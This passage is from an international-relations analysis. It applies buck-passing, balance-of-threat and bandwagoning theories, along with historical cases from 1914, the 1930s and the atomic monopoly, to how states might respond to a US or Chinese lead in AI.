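Stalin had said in 1925 that if war came, the Soviet Union would act last and tip the scales. In August 1939 he signed a nonaggression pact with Hitler, expecting Germany and the Western powers to wear each other out. One of his generals, back from the Spanish Civil War, had persuaded him that massed tank attacks would not work. When France fell in six weeks, Stalin complained, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?", according to his successor Nikita Khrushchev.

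In both 1914 and 1939, Russia could expect Germany to attack France before turning east, and had reason to delay because its army would be relatively stronger in two or three years. The tsar's government attacked at once in 1914, but Stalin waited in 1939. Christensen and Snyder reject ideology as the reason for the difference, since republican France and autocratic Russia had allied before 1914 despite their ideological differences. They think Stalin would also have attacked if he had known how quickly France would lose.

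Stalin's next actions fit the theory less well. The fall of France showed him that attack could win quickly, but he kept supplying Germany with oil and grain until it invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. By then, though, he had no major ally left on the continent to save.

The two periods are also a weak test of the theory because Christensen and Snyder designed it to explain them. Testing whether states balance reliably in general requires studies of many more cases over several centuries.

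### Was 1914 really a chain gang?

Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, argues that the logic of chain-ganging theory is flawed and that chain-ganging did not cause the outbreak of the First World War. According to the theory, as he describes it in a passage quoted by the international relations website E-IR, one ally is a hawk that wants war and the other is a dove that wants peace. The dove needs the hawk too much to restrain it. The hawk knows this, so it acts recklessly and drags the dove into war.

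Germany's alliance with Austria-Hungary did not force it to give its ally a free hand in July 1914. Germany encouraged Austria-Hungary to act against Serbia, although it had been able to restrain its ally before. In December 1912, Austria-Hungary gave up the idea of attacking Serbia because Germany withdrew its support, according to a post on the Cambridge University Press blog. Bismarck, who made the alliance, had been careful to keep that power. In the 1880s he insisted that Germany would fight only if Russia attacked without provocation and Austria-Hungary had cleared its actions with Berlin, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

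France does not look peaceful either. Its government encouraged Russia in 1912, and Williamson (2014) describes recent research that finds the Franco-Russian alliance more aggressive than historians used to think. Other scholars still defend the chain-gang account. Gartzke and Lupu (2012) argue that tight alliances let weaker partners control the stronger powers' foreign policy.

Christensen and Snyder replied in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* (2011) that Tierney had misread them. They wrote that they had tried to explain only why the war spread across the continent, not why it began. Their original article is less clear about this than they imply, because it also describes the war as largely the result of alliances magnifying local disputes. But Tierney's evidence doesn't refute the narrower claim. Even if Germany and Austria-Hungary wanted a war with Serbia, that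 doesn't explain why the war had to begin in Belgium, or why Russia sent an unprepared army into East Prussia. The belief that France might fall in weeks helps explain both.

### Weak governments and borrowed time

Randall Schweller attributed weak balancing to domestic politics. In *Unanswered Threats* (2006), he used the term "underbalancing" for a state's failure to respond, or to respond strongly enough, to a dangerous aggressor when a stronger response is necessary and possible. He expected it where leaders disagree about the threat, where the elite or society is deeply divided, and where a government fears losing power if it asks for sacrifices. France in the 1930s had all of these problems. It had no government when German troops marched into Austria on March 12, 1938, because one cabinet had resigned on March 10 and the next did not take office until March 13.

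*When states appease* makes a related argument about Britain's prime minister, Neville Chamberlain. He had to reduce the danger from Germany, but his party and the voters wanted money spent at home, and appeasement let him try to do both.

Christensen and Snyder accept that domestic politics mattered, but they argue that leaders still made strategic calculations based on how strong they thought defense was. The Soviet Union supports their case, since Stalin passed the buck without having to face voters or a parliament. The French evidence is harder to reconcile with their argument. In September 1938 Gamelin told French politicians that an attack on Germany's western defenses would be a bloodbath, then told Chamberlain that a joint attack would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder concede that the French often exaggerated the strength of defense because they wanted an excuse to wait for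 Britain. To that extent, the belief resulted from buck-passing rather than causing it.

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders appeased Hitler mainly to gain time to arm and find allies, and were not naive about him. They distinguish this motive from two others, settling a grievance for good and calming one enemy in order to face a worse one. British leaders thought by 1936 that the balance of power had already shifted toward Germany, and they expected rearmament to reverse this by the end of the decade.

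On this reading, Britain was balancing internally and wanted to postpone the fight. That fits the air force well, since British factories built about 15,000 military aircraft in 1940, against fewer than 11,000 in Germany, but it fits the army poorly, because the army had the lowest funding priority until 1939. Britain was arming to protect itself while still relying on France to hold the Germans on land, so it was postponing the fight and passing the buck at the same time.

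Delay helps the weaker side only if it improves faster than its opponent. Germany also used the time, and it gained more on land. It built new fortifications, acquired Czechoslovakia's arms factories and removed the Czech army from the war. By 1941 about 40% of German steel came from outside the country's 1937 borders.

British air policy also complicates the theory, because confidence in defense made Britain more willing to commit itself. Chamberlain gave way at Munich partly because he feared German bombers. He then moved spending from bombers to fighters, and by mid-1939 he thought a German air attack would probably fail, which made it easier for him to guarantee Poland. A state that believes its own cities are safe can find it easier to help an ally, even though believing that the ally is safe encourages it to leave the fighting to that ally.

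### What the theory predicts about AI

In a contest over AI, the belief that attack wins quickly corresponds to the belief that the first state to reach some level of capability will dominate the rest. Leaders who believe this have no time to see how an ally fares, so they would be expected to form tight blocs, promise support in advance and react strongly to any threat to a partner they need. The United States would need Taiwan for its chip factories. An American president who thought the chips made in the next two years would settle the race would have to defend Taiwan at once, whatever had started the crisis, much as Russia felt it had to rescue France.

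In AI, the belief that followers can catch up cheaply corresponds to confidence in defense. The theory predicts that governments with this belief will let others pay for frontier research, use open-weight models, and leave it to those with more to lose to sabotage a dangerous project. But a middle power may do the same just because it is poor, so free riding alone would not confirm the theory.

The advice people give fits the prediction fairly well. Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who expect a decisive lead, want a bloc of democracies, while RUSI, which sees less need for the very best models, advises countries to concentrate on using AI. But Christensen and Snyder were explaining what governments did, not what advisers recommended. If governments disagree about the future of frontier AI as much as the experts in CFR's survey did, the theory makes no clear prediction yet.

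Even without AI, some scholars expect American allies in Asia to pass the buck. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, thinks these allies will lose the option of hedging as the rivalry between the United States and China sharpens. Because defense has the advantage in the region, Richey expects them to leave the fighting to others more often than they rush to join it. AI could reverse this prediction if it led governments to believe that cyberattacks or drones could defeat an ally in days.

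Leaders could also misjudge AI for the same reasons earlier leaders misjudged war. Governments may conclude from DeepSeek's quick success that followers always catch up, just as the French concluded from trench warfare that defenders always hold. If unreleased models are now pulling ahead, that conclusion is already out of date. Interests could distort judgment as well. In 1914 the belief that attackers had the advantage served the generals' interests, and today the belief that the first mover wins serves AI companies that want chips, power and light regulation. A finance ministry has as good a reason to believe that waiting does little harm. Governments that wrongly expect to catch up could end up as exposed as Stalin was in June 1940, after France fell. Overestimating how decisive a lead will be is also dangerous, because governments might fight over one that would have faded within a year.

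### Where the analogy breaks

Europe had five or six great powers in these years, but there are only two in AI. By the theory's logic, the United States and China should avoid both buck-passing and chain-ganging. China cannot rely on another country to balance against American AI, because no other country is strong enough, and neither China nor the United States needs an ally's army to survive. Unlike Waltz's self-sufficient superpowers, though, the United States needs other countries' factories. The theory also covers only great powers, so it predicts little about Japan or Germany, which can still pass the buck to Washington.

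Nuclear weapons make it harder to defeat a great power in weeks. Christensen and Snyder thought a world of several nuclear powers might resemble the 1880s, when each of Germany's possible victims looked too strong to attack and the belief that defense had the advantage kept the peace. The exception would be states with small, vulnerable arsenals, which might still need allies to deter an attack. An AI system that could find and destroy nuclear forces would put more states in that position and bring back some of the fears of 1914.

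In 1914, governments controlled the armies they promised to use, but today American companies own most of the leading AI models and data centers. Washington can order a company to withhold a model from foreigners, as it did in June 2026, but would find it harder to make a company share its best model with Japan and reserve enough computing capacity to run it there. Companies also decide how fast to develop AI. If one of them let its models take over most of its research, Chinese intelligence might see this as the start of an American bid for dominance, even though no American official had ordered it.

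## How often coalitions have formed against the strongest state

The crises of 1914 and the 1930s show how governments misjudged particular threats, but they are too few to show how often states unite against the strongest state. Political scientists have therefore counted alliances over five centuries and studied rivalries between states as far back as ancient Assyria. They found that coalitions form much more readily against some dominant states than against others, and that many form too late or break up.

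### Land powers and sea powers

In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) studied the coalitions that great powers formed over the last five centuries. They treated Europe as one system, led by its strongest land power, and the wider world as another, led by the strongest naval and commercial power. In both systems they asked whether great powers allied against the leader, so they did not count a state that only armed itself as balancing.

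Such coalitions were frequent in Europe, but they did not form against every leading state. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), an earlier conference paper by the same two scholars, reports that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker ones. Fiammenghi took his threshold of about a third of military capabilities from this European research.

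By contrast, they found that great powers seldom allied against the leading sea power and more often allied with it. The more naval power the leader had, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it were.

Levy and Thompson explain the difference by what each kind of power can do to other states. A large army can invade, seize land and remove a government, while a navy mostly protects trade. A state that dominates markets can profit from other great powers without ruling them. Other states may resent the terms of trade, but they fear invasion far more. They may also want the sea power's help against a threatening neighbor, or a share in the trade it protects. In 1915 the British writer Norman Angell argued that the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism" because only militarism encroached on social and political freedom.

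England and France attacked the Dutch Republic in 1672, when it was the leading trading state. By the end of 1673, Spain and the Austrian Habsburgs had joined the Dutch because they feared Louis XIV's army more than Dutch ships. England made peace with the Dutch a few months later. Britain faced a coalition during the American War of Independence, and by the end of 1780 it was fighting France, Spain and the Dutch. All three had fleets and colonies, which fits Levy and Thompson's view that sea powers threaten each other more than they threaten land powers.

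The counts alone do not show whether great powers left the leading sea power alone because they did not fear it or because they could not match it. The leading sea powers that Levy and Thompson name (the Dutch Republic, Britain and the United States) also had more representative governments than most of their rivals, which may have reassured other states as much as their small armies did.

The United States is today's leading naval and commercial power. If the pattern at sea extends to AI, fewer coalitions would form against it as the American lead grew. That is plausible as long as the United States uses AI mainly to sell services and control access to markets. But AI would resemble an army if it let the United States remotely disable another country's nuclear forces or take over its government's networks. The Dutch and British navies could not do anything like that to another great power,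 so their history is a poor guide to how states would react.

If China took the lead, the European pattern might fit better. *By Land or by Sea* (Paine, 2025) classifies China and Russia as continental powers, which put their resources into armies and try to dominate weaker neighbors. China has land borders with 14 countries, including India and Russia.

Some analysts think American power already provokes balancing. Defense Priorities (2024), a think tank that favors a more restrained American foreign policy, argues that the United States unites its adversaries by pursuing primacy. China and Russia cooperate more than they did in the 1990s, but neither has promised to fight for the other, so a count of formal alliances would miss whatever balancing they are doing.

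### Outside modern Europe

Levy and Thompson doubted that either of their patterns would hold in other systems. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies of other systems, from Assyria in the ninth century BCE to East Asia in the nineteenth century CE, including Greece, Rome, India, China and the Americas. In the book, a state counts as balancing only if it tries to stop the leading state from dominating the whole system, whether by forming alliances, arming or copying the leading state's methods. Allying with the leading state against a local enemy counts as bandwagoning.

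In these cases, one state repeatedly came to dominate. In 853 BCE, about a dozen rulers from Syria and the surrounding region fought Assyria at Qarqar and apparently stopped its advance. Their coalition later broke up, and in 732 Assyria captured Damascus, which had led the coalition. The Babylonians and Medes destroyed the Assyrian capital in 612, which could support the view that balances always return, but this was 120 years after Damascus fell.

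In China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals between 230 and 221 BCE. The rivals had earlier formed coalitions against Qin, but it split these coalitions with bribes and separate deals. According to ancient Chinese histories, Qin bribed the chief minister of Qi, Qi stood aside while Qin conquered the other five, and Qi then surrendered without a fight.

Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons besides buck-passing why such resistance fails. Governments are often unsure which rival is the most dangerous, and weakening one may help another. Reforms that would strengthen a state also tend to hurt powerful people inside it, who oppose them.

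Two conditions that helped ancient empires grow could also help an AI leader. Better administration and faster communication let rulers control more territory, and AI might let a dominant state supervise others with far fewer officials and soldiers. States also found it easier to dominate others when they could use what they gained from one conquest to make the next. A country that uses its AI models to build better ones gets a similar advantage without conquest.

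When one state threatened to dominate Europe, new powers could enter from the continent's edges to oppose it, as Russia and later the United States did. A global contest has no great powers outside it that could do the same, although India or another country could still become a serious competitor in AI.

The eight cases probably overstate how often one state prevails, because Rome, Qin and Assyria are famous for building empires. Some coalitions did succeed. In 480 and 479 BCE, a minority of the Greek city-states defeated a Persian invasion, although Thebes and others sided with Persia. But the theory is supposed to hold in all periods, and the eight cases are enough to refute that.

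Reviewing four books on the subject in 2009, Daniel Nexon reaches a similar conclusion in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* He thinks the evidence rules out the stronger versions of the theory. A weaker version might hold up, but it has to separate how states behave from the outcome, because states may arm and ally much as Waltz expected and still end up under one dominant power.

### Arming rather than allying

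Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, defend the theory by looking for evidence of balancing in states' own military efforts rather than in alliances. They argue that since 1816 great powers have consistently armed against their rivals and copied their rivals' military advances. For example, Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, which outclassed all earlier battleships, in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service by October 1909. Parent and Rosato find almost no firm balancing coalitions in peacetime, and argue that great powers usually avoided alliances because they doubted that allies would help.

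Parent and Rosato's finding is hard to reconcile with the frequent European coalitions that Levy and Thompson report, though Levy and Thompson cover a longer period and use a looser standard. Much depends on which alliances count as "firm". The alliance between France and Russia, for example, was weak until about 1912. NATO looks like an exception, unless Britain and France were no longer great powers by 1949.

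Parent and Rosato's account fits China, which is making its own AI chips and copying American methods instead of gathering allies. It gives less reason to expect that a rival could catch up in time. Germany could take almost three years to build its battleship because Britain also needed years to build a fleet of them. The finding also covers only great powers, so it offers little hope to Canada or South Korea, which cannot match the United States by building alone.

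### Few cases and disputed counts

Five centuries of data contain only about half a dozen bids to dominate Europe and even fewer leading sea powers. The bids were also not independent of each other. England, the Dutch Republic and Austria allied against Louis XIV in 1689 and again in 1701, so the second alliance is hardly a separate test of whether states balance.

Scholars also have to decide whom an alliance was against. The treaty the Soviet Union and China signed in February 1950 named Japan and any state allied with it. A scholar who takes the wording literally would record the treaty as a precaution against a defeated country, while one who thinks the real target was the United States would record it as a coalition against the leading sea power.

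Experts disagree about how power is distributed today. Brooks and Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the United States is still so far ahead that the world has only one pole. *The End of the American Era*, a reply to them, uses the indicators they prefer and concludes that they are wrong.

These studies are hard to apply to AI mainly because an AI lead could open within months. Napoleon's enemies had years to recover from their defeats, and nobody can infer from such wars how governments would respond to a shift that fast.

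### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest precedent for a sudden lead is the period from July 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. After Hiroshima everyone knew that the bomb worked, but very few people knew how many the United States had. In mid-1946 it had nine. Even Truman did not learn the details until April 1947, and the low number shocked him.

The Soviet Union responded by building its own bomb. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a committee to produce it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American project, had already given Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

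Fuchs could not give the Soviets uranium, which they badly lacked. Since 1944 the United States and Britain had been trying to buy up the world's supply, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, thought the Soviets might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. But Soviet teams found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in occupied Germany, and miners dug more there and in Czechoslovakia. Three weeks after the first Soviet test, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

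This suggests that it may be hard to predict how long chip controls will hold back a rival. It does not prove that the controls will fail, because only a few companies can make advanced chips, while uranium ore exists in many countries.

Its atomic monopoly gave the United States little power over Soviet behavior. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with at talks in London in September 1945, but the talks ended without agreement. The Soviets kept control of Eastern Europe and rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. In June 1948 they blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. It still had to supply the city by air for almost a year.

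The bomb was more useful for protecting allies. American forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, but the United States could still promise to defend Western Europe. The bomb may also have helped keep Stalin from shooting at the planes that supplied Berlin. It is hard to know how much more it deterred, since nobody has shown that he planned to invade Western Europe.

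When only the United States had the atomic bomb, Western European governments allied with it instead of balancing against it. Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a defense treaty in March 1948 and joined the United States in NATO in April 1949. The Soviet army was close to them and most of the American army was across an ocean, so their choice fits Levy and Thompson's pattern of alliances with the leading sea power.

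Britain also built its own bomb. In August 1946 the United States passed a law that ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, despite wartime promises to continue it. Five months later a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb alone, and Britain tested it in October 1952. Britain wanted American protection but did not trust the United States to share the technology.

The American atomic monopoly was not a decisive strategic advantage, mainly because the United States had too few bombs for most of that period. The stockpile grew from 13 in mid-1947 to about 50 a year later and about 170 in mid-1949, doubling every six or seven months, about as fast as METR's time horizon for AI models did from 2019 to 2025. Even so, an American military committee concluded in May 1949 that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender,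 and would not seriously hinder its army's advance into Western Europe.

Each new bomb needed its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which took months to produce. A developer that has finished training a model can run thousands of copies almost at once if it has the chips. The Soviet Union had time to catch up partly because the United States spent the years from 1945 to 1949 turning a scientific lead into a usable arsenal. An AI leader with enough data centers might need much less time to put its lead to use.

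## Which AI leader looks threatening, and to whom

Walt developed balance-of-threat theory to explain choices like Western Europe's alliance with the United States in 1949. He notes in *Testing theories of alliance formation* that the United States produced about 40% of the world's output in 1950 and the Soviet Union 13.5%. If states simply allied against the strongest state, Western Europe should have sided with the Soviet Union.

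### Walt's theory and its tests

Walt argues that states ally against whichever state threatens them most. How threatening a state looks depends on four things:

- **Total power**, meaning its population, economy, technology and armed forces together.
- **Nearness**, because a state can usually do more harm to a neighbor than to a distant country.
- **Offensive capability**, meaning forces that can attack others as well as defend their own country.
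- **Perceived intentions**, meaning what other governments think it wants.

In 1950 the Soviet Union was weaker than the United States but looked more threatening to many states. As Walt recalls in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (2026), a column for *Foreign Policy*, it was close to many of them, had a large army suited to conquest, and openly wanted to spread communism. The United States was an ocean away and did not seek territory in Europe.

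The theory also explains why coalitions often grow much stronger than their enemy. At the start of the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of the world's industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After Russia left the war and the United States entered it, Germany's opponents had 51.7%. States that cared only about power would have had no reason to keep joining the stronger side.

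Walt's book *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) tested the theory on the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. Governments there mostly worried about each other and turned to the superpowers for help. The Saudi and Jordanian royal families were old rivals, for example, but they allied in 1962 against Nasser's Egypt, which encouraged the overthrow of monarchies. According to Wikisum's *Walt*, a set of students' notes on the book, he found balancing far more common than bandwagoning, which became likely only when a state was very weak, had no allies available or faced a war already under way. He also rejected the idea that foreign aid makes alliances more likely. If the same is true of AI, cheap access to models will not by itself win the leader many allies.

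He then studied Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. Iran and Turkey were a hard test, because weak states bordering a superpower should be among the most likely to bandwagon. In 1946 Iran faced a Soviet-backed rebel government in its province of Azerbaijan. Prime Minister Ahmad Qavam first tried conciliation, agreeing to an oil deal with Moscow and bringing three members of Iran's communist party into his cabinet. When this achieved little, he repeatedly asked the Americans what help he could expect, and they told him that Iran was primarily responsible for its own independence. Qavam removed the communists in October anyway, on the Shah's orders. The United States didn't announce a sale of military equipment until 11 days later.

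Walt takes Iran's resistance as evidence that a threatened state will resist without a firm promise of help. Several historians think private encouragement from the American ambassador was crucial, which makes the case less clear. But Iran still resisted a much stronger neighbor, as the ambassador had encouraged it to do.

### Reading intentions after the fact

Critics object that scholars can make the theory fit any outcome. If a state balanced, they can say it felt threatened, and if it didn't, they can say it thought the other side's intentions were harmless. Walt is open to this objection when he writes that the slow response to Nazi Germany ended once events had made Hitler's aims clear. That may be true, but it would not have helped anyone predict in 1936 what Britain would do.

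Walt replies that measuring threats would be difficult, but so is measuring power. This only partly answers the objection, because economists can estimate a country's output before a war, but its intentions often become clear only after it acts. A better defense is to use evidence of what governments thought before they chose sides. Walt does this for Iran, whose Shah told American officials in 1943 that he wanted American interest in Iran to grow.

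Similar evidence exists today from Denmark, whose intelligence service wrote in its annual outlook that the United States was using economic threats to get its way and no longer ruled out force, even against allies (Tabatabai and Drennan 2026). President Trump wanted Greenland, which is Danish territory. If Denmark later moves away from the United States, researchers won't have to infer from that move whether it felt threatened.

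### What AI does to the four factors

AI adds to total power if a country can turn better models into wealth and weapons. Its effects on the other three factors are harder to judge.

Distance has long made the United States an attractive ally. Kelly (2025), in *My Latest for Foreign Affairs*, argues that the country is too far from many Eurasian countries to threaten them directly but strong enough to help them against their neighbors. An ocean still protects Germany from an American invasion, but not from an attack on its electricity grid by models running in Virginia. Hackers could attack from overseas before AI, but they needed skilled people for each difficult target. Capable models could let an AI leader attack many targets at once.

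A supplier can also harm a country from a distance by switching off the AI that the country's hospitals and ministries depend on. The United States could do this more easily to its allies than to China, which runs its own models. Walt argued that nearby states are more threatening, but he meant geographic distance, so his theory leaves out this kind of exposure.

Offensive capability is difficult to judge because the same models serve attack and defense. A government learns much less from seeing a neighbor buy a model that banks also want for their own security than from seeing it buy large numbers of tanks.

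Intentions have always been hard to read, but preparing for a conventional war involves thousands of people, and neighbors can see reservists reporting for duty and trains moving troops. A few officials and engineers could direct an AI attack without any of these signs. Allies also have to judge the intentions of the government and the companies that own the models. Whatever its motive, the American order of June 2026 showed allies that Washington would cut them off without consulting them.

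If rivals and allies can't tell what the leader's models could do to them, they have to judge the threat more by what they think the leader wants. The American government's general behavior may therefore affect how others see its AI more than anything it says about AI does.

### Are America's friends balancing against it?

In his January column, Walt asks whether friendly states have begun to balance against the United States. He thinks its allies stayed loyal after the Cold War partly out of habit, but also because they wanted insurance, got protection cheaply, and were spared Washington's worst behavior. In his second term, Trump claimed Canada, Greenland and the Panama Canal, used tariffs to force concessions, and threatened Denmark with military force.

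This is close to a test of intentions alone, because geography has not changed and Foreign Policy's *How Realistic Is Carney's Call to Action?* (2026) points out that American power has not changed much either. Walt, who does not discuss AI, sees former friends reducing their dependence on the United States and making new arrangements with one another, and possibly with its adversaries. His main example is Carney's trip to Beijing in January 2026 to announce a new strategic partnership.

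Walt (2026), in *The Predatory Hegemon*, gives more examples. Canada wants to double its exports to countries other than the United States within a decade. Vietnam has expanded its military ties with Russia. In March 2025, China, Japan and South Korea held their first trade negotiations in five years. But Walt concedes that the United States will not face a "vast countervailing coalition", because it is too strong and too well placed.

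Most of these moves are about trade. They look more like hedging than balancing, or at most like soft balancing (restraining a stronger state by non-military means). Kelly and Poast found in 2022 that Trump's first term had not driven allies away, and in late 2025 they still saw no defections. European leaders kept flattering Trump and relying on American intelligence and logistics to support Ukraine. Japan and South Korea accepted his demands for investment. Kelly thinks allies put up with this partly because their armed forces depend heavily on American systems, and partly because decades of protection have made them helpless.

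The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will U.S. Allies Succeed in Hedging Against the United States?* (2026) describes some attempts at hedging that achieved little. Portugal ruled out buying American F-35 fighters in spring 2025 because it doubted the United States would be a reliable supplier, but went ahead with the purchase by the end of the year. Canada secured lower Chinese tariffs on canola oil through Prime Minister Mark Carney's trip to China, but had to open its market to Chinese electric cars in return.

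Walt is probably right about the direction allies are moving, but they have not yet done much that counts as balancing. Stronger evidence would be allies building their own satellites, intelligence networks and command systems so they could fight without the Americans. Kelly and Poast expect noticeable hedging over about ten years. That would be soon enough in an ordinary rivalry, but a government that needs ten years to loosen its ties could still be wholly dependent on American AI when a decisive lead appeared.

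### Whom people trust with AI

Opinion surveys give some evidence about intentions from before governments choose sides. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report a Pew survey of 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, plus 3,605 Americans in March. It asked how much people trusted several governments, including the European Union (EU), to regulate the use of AI effectively. These are the percentages who had some or a lot of trust:

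| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Median of 25 countries** | 53 | 37 | 27 |
| **Germany** | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| **France** | 47 | 21 | 17 |
| **Britain** | 56 | 37 | 24 |
| **Canada** | 57 | 33 | 17 |
| **Japan** | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| **South Korea** | 53 | 58 | 21 |
| **India** | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| **Indonesia** | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| **Nigeria** | 72 | 79 | 79 |

People in rich democracies mostly distrusted China more than the United States, while Indonesians trusted China more. The EU's high trust score is weak evidence about perceived threats because the EU has no frontier models.

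A person can think Washington regulates AI badly without fearing that it will use AI against their country. The answers also seem to reflect general feelings about each country. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that in Turkey, 57% of people with a favorable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12% of those with an unfavorable view. Trust also differed by political leaning, with 53% of Australians on the right trusting the United States, compared with 15% of those on the left. Pew finished its survey before the Greenland crisis of January 2026 and the June order, so trust in the United States may have fallen since.

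A 2026 poll by the consultancy Public First covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. People in 11 of them saw China as ahead in AI, including at least 40% of respondents in Canada, Britain and France, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports that only 23% of Germans thought the United States was ahead. Those who put China ahead were probably wrong, given how much more compute the United States has. But Walt's theory depends on how threats are perceived, and many people in allied countries see China as both stronger and less trustworthy.

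The American advantage in trust may not last. The Lowy Institute's *Trust in China* (2026) finds that 28% of Australians trust China to act responsibly in the world, up eight points in a year and three points behind the United States, though the question was not about AI.

### The view from Germany, Japan and the United Arab Emirates

The table below scores the two AI powers from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on each factor. Nearness includes both distance and dependence on that power's computing. The scores are rough judgments. Walt offers no formula for combining them, so the overall score here is the sum of the first three multiplied by the score for hostile intentions, because a friendly state's power is not much of a threat. For example, no American government plans against Britain, even though British nuclear missiles could destroy American cities.

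| Seen from | State | AI power | Nearness | Offensive capability | Hostile intentions | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany** | United States | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| | China | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| **Japan** | United States | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| | China | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| **UAE** | United States | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| | China | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The scores for intentions partly follow Pew's figures. In Germany, 56% distrusted the United States on AI and 65% distrusted China, so both get a 2. In Japan, 32% distrusted the United States and 73% distrusted China. Pew did not survey the UAE, but neither power has threatened it, and Walt notes that the United States gave it special access to advanced chips.

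Germany's result makes sense once Russia is included. Russia has little AI power (1), but it is fairly near (2) and gets a 3 for both offensive capability and hostile intentions. These scores multiply to 18. The theory therefore predicts that Germany will stay allied with the United States against Russia while trying to depend less on the United States, mainly by working with other Europeans. It also predicts that Germany will not turn to China, which could not replace American protection. This is roughly what is happening. Kelly sees German defense spending shifting toward European producers, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, says Europeans are discussing a shared nuclear umbrella.

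The prediction for Germany is fragile, though, because a change in German opinion of American intentions could reverse it without any change in American AI. The American score would fall to 8, the lowest of the three, if Germans thought American intentions were friendly, and rise to 24, the highest, if they thought those intentions were as hostile as Russia's.

Japan's case is much clearer. Even if the Japanese gave the United States a 3 for hostile intentions, that would only tie it with China. The theory predicts that Japan will stay close to the United States, accept expensive terms and avoid depending on Chinese models. *Trump Is Teaching the World to Fear America* (2026) describes Japan, India, Australia and Vietnam tightening their security ties with Washington as China rose. Thailand is also an American ally, but it feels less threatened by China, and research from the University of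 Maryland finds that the alliance has therefore mattered less to it over the past two decades.

The UAE's main worry is Iran, which has little AI power (1) but is very near (3), has many missiles and drones (2) and looks hostile (3). These scores multiply to 18. The theory predicts that the UAE will rely on American protection and keep trading with China, unless Washington makes it choose. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The Shortcomings of US Transactionalism* (2026) describes a week in which Iran fired on countries hosting American forces. Gulf states still resisted pressure to pay Washington for protecting the Strait of Hormuz and offered trade and investment deals instead. That week, Xi Jinping was in Shanghai presenting China as the champion of an open AI order.

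Walt's theory predicts that all three countries will stay with the United States, but they might stay because they depend on it too much to leave. The two explanations differ on what happens if American behavior gets worse. If threat drives their choices, Germany should pull away sooner than Japan, because Japan has China next door. If dependence does, both should move slowly, since both host American forces and rely on American technology. Germany has so far done more to distance itself, which supports Walt, but this could also be because it has the EU to fall back on and Japan has nothing comparable.

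## When weaker states align with the leader

Siding with the strongest state, as Germany and Japan do, is not always bandwagoning. To judge whether a lead in AI draws other states toward the leader, one has to know why they join, what they give up, and whether they can still leave.

### Joining from fear

Walt treats bandwagoning as a form of giving in. In a definition quoted in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, the weaker state makes unequal concessions, accepts a subordinate role and tolerates wrongful acts by its stronger partner. A weak state without allies is most likely to accept such terms if it thinks it can appease the stronger state.

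Poland's policy in the 1930s shows how much allies matter. Savic and Shirkey recount in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* (2017) that Poland declared its loyalty to France in the Rhineland crisis of 1936, but France did nothing. The Polish foreign minister, Józef Beck, then tried to improve relations with Germany. In 1938 he was still willing to fight beside Britain and France if they defended Czechoslovakia, and he sent the Czechs his own ultimatum only after Britain and France had given in to Hitler. Poland took the area around the city of Těšín, and within a year Germany invaded Poland.

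Beck wanted both safety and land, so it is hard to say which motive drove him. He also wrongly hoped that Germany would settle for a deal. A state that joins a stronger one out of fear risks the same mistake, because it usually gives up its other options before it learns the stronger state's intentions.

### Joining for profit

Schweller argues that Walt found little bandwagoning because he studied only states that faced a serious threat. Other states choose sides too, and they often join the likely winner because they expect to gain from it. In 1670, for example, Louis XIV promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and territory near the mouth of the Scheldt if he joined an attack on the Dutch.

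Schweller sorts states by how much they would sacrifice to gain more, minus how much they would sacrifice to defend what they have. If the result is strongly negative, the state is content and will balance or leave others to do so. If it is strongly positive, the state is a "wolf" that attacks others. "Jackals" also want more, but they have limited aims and follow a wolf for a share of the spoils. "Lambs" would sacrifice little for either purpose and often bandwagon. Content states can also join the stronger side if it is defending an order they like.

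States may even align with a power just because they expect it to lead in the future. Schweller thinks the Soviet Union won over more countries by launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, than by military pressure. AI could easily have this effect, because governments can take an impressive model as a sign that the country that built it will dominate, long before the model changes any military balance.

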